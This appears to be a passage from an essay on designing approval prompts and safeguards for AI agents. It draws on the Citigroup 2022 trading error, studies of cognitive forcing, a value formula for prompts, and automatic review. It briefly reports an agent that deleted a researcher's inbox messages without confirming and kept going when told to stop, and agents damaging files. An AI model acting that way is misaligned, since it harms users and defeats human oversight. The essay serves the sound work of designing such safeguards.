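On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London approved a share sale more than three thousand times as large as intended, although the correct total was on the screen. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees firms' conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute.

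The trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader then checked the size in a field that normally showed the value of the order. That morning the price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

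A pop-up then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of these were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, the only kind a trader could override. One soft block concerned the order's total value, but without price data it showed only a message that the total couldn't be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

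The hard blocks removed 58 of the 349 orders. A final box then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
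| Suspended by the trading system after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The notices don't explain why the trader accepted the $196 billion. The trader may not have read the figure, or may have misread billions as millions. By then the trader had already seen the false but reassuring −58,000,000, and the software had just shown hundreds of warnings that one click could dismiss. The PRA concluded that the pop-ups were of limited use because traders could easily click through them.

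The trader found the mistake by comparing two numbers. At 09:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader checked a risk report, expecting the desk to have a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose. The report instead showed a growing $800 million position that would gain if share prices fell. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and cancelled the rest.

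### Making people use the figure

An approval prompt can require more than a click. In the experiment with the running count, far more people noticed the new instruction when they had to wait, swipe across the text or retype it. Browser designers have used milder obstacles, such as additional clicks. Felt and colleagues report that these raise the share of people who turn back by 2% to 15%, but warn that some people may not find the way to continue and may switch to another browser.

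Whether typing a confirmation helps depends on what people have to type. The Citigroup trader might have stopped if the final box had required typing the order's total, "196 billion". Typing the intended value, "58 million", would have helped only if the software compared it with the order. In the customer database, typing "12,000" could show the employee that the deletion is too large, but typing "50" wouldn't help if the agent were about to delete 50 real customers instead of 50 test accounts. To catch that mistake, she should have to type the name of the table or customer group. Whatever she types, she'll probably learn to copy it without thinking if she has to do it twenty times a day.

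A forced delay gives her time to read but doesn't make her read. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises research in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. A 30-second delay on each of 50 prompts a day would add up to 25 minutes.

She could also predict the number before the prompt reveals it, so that she has something to compare the agent's figure with that the figure hasn't influenced. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar idea along with two other ways of making people think first. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, and correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

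Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer by themselves before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, and the table combines them:

| Identifying the right ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
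| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Thinking first helped people reject bad suggestions, but it did not significantly improve their answers overall. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, so people may also have rejected more good suggestions. If the same happened with approval prompts, people would approve a smaller share of both unsafe and legitimate actions.

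The systems that made participants think first seemed more complex to them. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they trusted and liked least. With the systems that made people think first, the share of completely correct answers to questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard. It rose from 3% to 6% among the others, which could be chance.

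Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Asking people to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking how the result would change if a step were different reduced it less, although people rated that question as more helpful. Asking both questions had no clear advantage.

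A question about the agent's assumption would suit the customer clean-up. The prompt could ask, "The agent assumes that customers who have not visited the website are inactive. Is that right?" An employee who knows that many customers order by phone could answer right away.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment, in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three ways of making them think first reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The paper also describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. That favours previews whose figures the employee can check quickly, for example by opening a list of 120 orders, since she can't search 12,000 records by hand.

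### A second approver

Another option is to require two people to approve a proposal. If each catches 13.6% of harmful proposals, as in Anthropic's test, and they judge independently, together they catch about 25%. If each catches half, together they catch 75%. The gain is smaller if the second person assumes the first has checked.

Citigroup's records show both the appeal of this safeguard and its weakness. After a trading error in 2018, the firm told the PRA that traders would need a senior desk head's approval to place orders at any market price. In 2022, other staff were supposed to watch for errors while the $196 billion order ran. The usual team was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader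 had cancelled the sale.

These teams monitored orders that were already running, so this evidence doesn't directly test a second approver. It does suggest that a second person needs the right figure and a clear duty to act on it. For a large deletion, the software could send the preview to a colleague without showing that the employee has approved the deletion, so that the colleague has to judge it independently.

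### Limits that nobody can click through

A limit on the total value of an order would have stopped the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had such a limit from 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm did not introduce one in London until eleven days after the error.

London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, but that was 34 times the entire sale the trader intended. Because the limit applied to each stock separately, 291 orders that were each within it went through together. An agent could get past a limit on single commands in the same way, for example by deleting 1,000 records twelve times. A limit should therefore cover the total an agent deletes in a day or in a task.

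Limits can also become too loose over time. Another of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a given percentage. Staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have stopped more of the sale.

An instruction to an agent cannot replace a limit in the software. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and kept going when she told it to stop.

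Users may not be the best people to set these limits. In Yan's experiment, most of the rules people set were "ask". These rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once setup time was counted. They covered whole categories, such as spending money, and people may find it easier to commit to a numerical limit such as "never spend more than £100". Administrators can also set the rules for everyone. Wang and colleagues report that Cursor, a coding tool, lets administrators choose between allowing an action, showing a warning, requiring a stronger confirmation and refusing it.

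For the customer database, a limit of 1,000 records would block larger deletions even if the employee clicked in a hurry, but it would also block the harmless deletion of 12,000 duplicates. Somebody would then have to raise the limit deliberately, which takes more thought than clicking "Approve".

### What one prompt is worth

Every prompt costs something, even when people approve it. The average value of showing one is:

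value = q × s × L − (1 − q) × f × B − R

Here q is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that people catch, and L is the loss they avoid by catching one. The share of harmless actions they refuse is f, the loss from each wrong refusal is B, and the loss from time spent reading is R.

Suppose one action in 500 is harmful (q = 0.002) and would cost the company £50,000. If people caught every harmful action, each prompt would save £100 on average. If they caught 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, it would save £13.60, and if they caught 50%, it would save £50.

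The costs need some assumptions. In Anthropic's data, users refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts, so f is probably about 3% at most there. Let a wrong refusal cost £200, the better part of a day's work, and let reading cost a penny a second. An ordinary prompt takes 15 seconds to read and one with a preview takes 30:

| Prompt | Harmful caught | Harmless refused | Loss avoided | Cost of refusals | Reading | Value |
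|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6% | 3% | £13.60 | £5.99 | £0.15 | £7.46 |
| Useful preview | 50% | 3% | £50.00 | £5.99 | £0.30 | £43.71 |
| Alarming preview | 50% | 25% | £50.00 | £49.90 | £0.30 | −£0.20 |

The useful preview is worth nearly six times as much as the ordinary prompt. With the alarming preview, people refuse just as many harmful actions, but they also refuse a quarter of the harmless ones, which leaves the preview with no value. Reading time has little effect on the value in any row.

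A prompt is not worth showing if its value is negative, which happens when harmful actions are rarer than this:

q = (f × B + R) / (s × L + f × B)

With the figures above, the ordinary prompt is worth showing only if at least about 1 action in 1,100 is harmful. With the useful preview, the threshold is about 1 in 4,000. If q stays at 1 in 500, the ordinary prompt is worth showing only for losses above about £22,600, and the preview only for losses above about £6,300.

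The loss L should account for the chance that the action can be undone. If the company can undo 90% of its £50,000 mistakes for £500 each, L falls to £5,450, which is too low for even the useful preview to justify an interruption.

The formula treats each prompt separately, which makes frequent prompts look better than they are. A prompt for a trivial action can do harm by making people less attentive to a later prompt that matters. If people catch 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the ordinary prompt loses £1.14, unless they have also stopped refusing harmless actions.

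### When to interrupt a long task

An agent that books a trip or edits a set of pictures may take dozens of steps. If it asks about every step, the user might as well do the work themselves. If it asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, a CHI 2026 conference paper, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate which checks would save the most time.

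They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked through the steps until they found the first error, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The model adds up the time for all of this. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

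T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [d + e + r + V(m − 1)]

The check takes time c. If there is no error, the user continues from step j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from there to the end. The sum covers each step m at which the first error could have occurred. If the first error was at step m, the user spends d finding it and e explaining the correction, the agent spends r redoing steps m to j, and the task continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to check.

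Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent gets each right 70% of the time. Each check takes a minute, as does looking at each step to find an error. If the agent also needs a minute to redo a step, checking only at the end takes 4.3 minutes on average, and checking after each step takes 4.6. If redoing a step takes ten minutes, checking only at the end takes 15.9 minutes and checking after each step takes 12.3, so the extra check after the first step saves time. Both comparisons leave out the time spent explaining corrections, which doesn't affect the choice.

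Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at the recommended points, instead of once at the end, cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Of the participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

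Six of every seven tasks contained an error, and the model was based on the assumption that the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right. The recommended number of checks would be lower for a more reliable agent.

The model also measures only time, so a wrong deletion counts only as the time needed to redo some steps. Its checks come after a step, which is too late to undo a sent email or a deletion without a backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk as well as time, and studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

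### Replacing most prompts

The case for showing far fewer prompts is strong. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of agents damaging or exposing files. Most of these involved automatic approval, and a better preview can't help someone who has switched the prompts off.

In Anthropic's test, automatic review caught 89% of the dangerous commands. With the figures above, it would be worth more than the useful preview as long as it blocked fewer than about 23% of harmless actions. The real share is probably much lower, because at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included any blocked action, and a session can contain many actions.

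Anthropic also had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different work. In one case inside the company, the automatic reviewer stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes on roughly two thousand groups of running programs, so no person had to notice the number.

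Anthropic's reviewer blocks some actions even if the user wants them. For example, it never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

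*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar order: block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send only the remainder to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anybody can undo them. The company with the customer database might use these rules:

| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Delete a customer with an open order | The software blocks it |
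| Delete more than 1,000 records in a day | The software blocks it until an administrator raises the limit |
| Delete up to 1,000 records that a tested backup covers | The agent goes ahead, and the employee can undo it for 30 days |
| Email the deleted customers | The employee decides |

Rules like these work when the company can define in advance what counts as a mistake. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more than another but was better connected to public transport. The users couldn't decide whether this was an error. Neither a spending limit nor a reviewer that looks for danger would settle it, because the answer depends on how much the traveller minds walking.

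People seem willing to consider such questions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Participants in Yan's experiment may also have chosen "ask" so often because they wanted to decide about a lounge pass or travel insurance when each came up. Some, however, then approved actions they had earlier ruled out.

A prompt about a preference needs different figures from a prompt about a possible mistake. The traveller needs the price difference and the walking time, and if the booking has free cancellation, the agent can book first and ask later. For the clean-up, the software can protect open orders and keep a backup without asking anyone, but it can't determine whether the company wants to win back 12,000 customers who haven't bought anything for two years. The agent should ask before it writes the command, while the employee can still choose to send those customers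 an offer instead.
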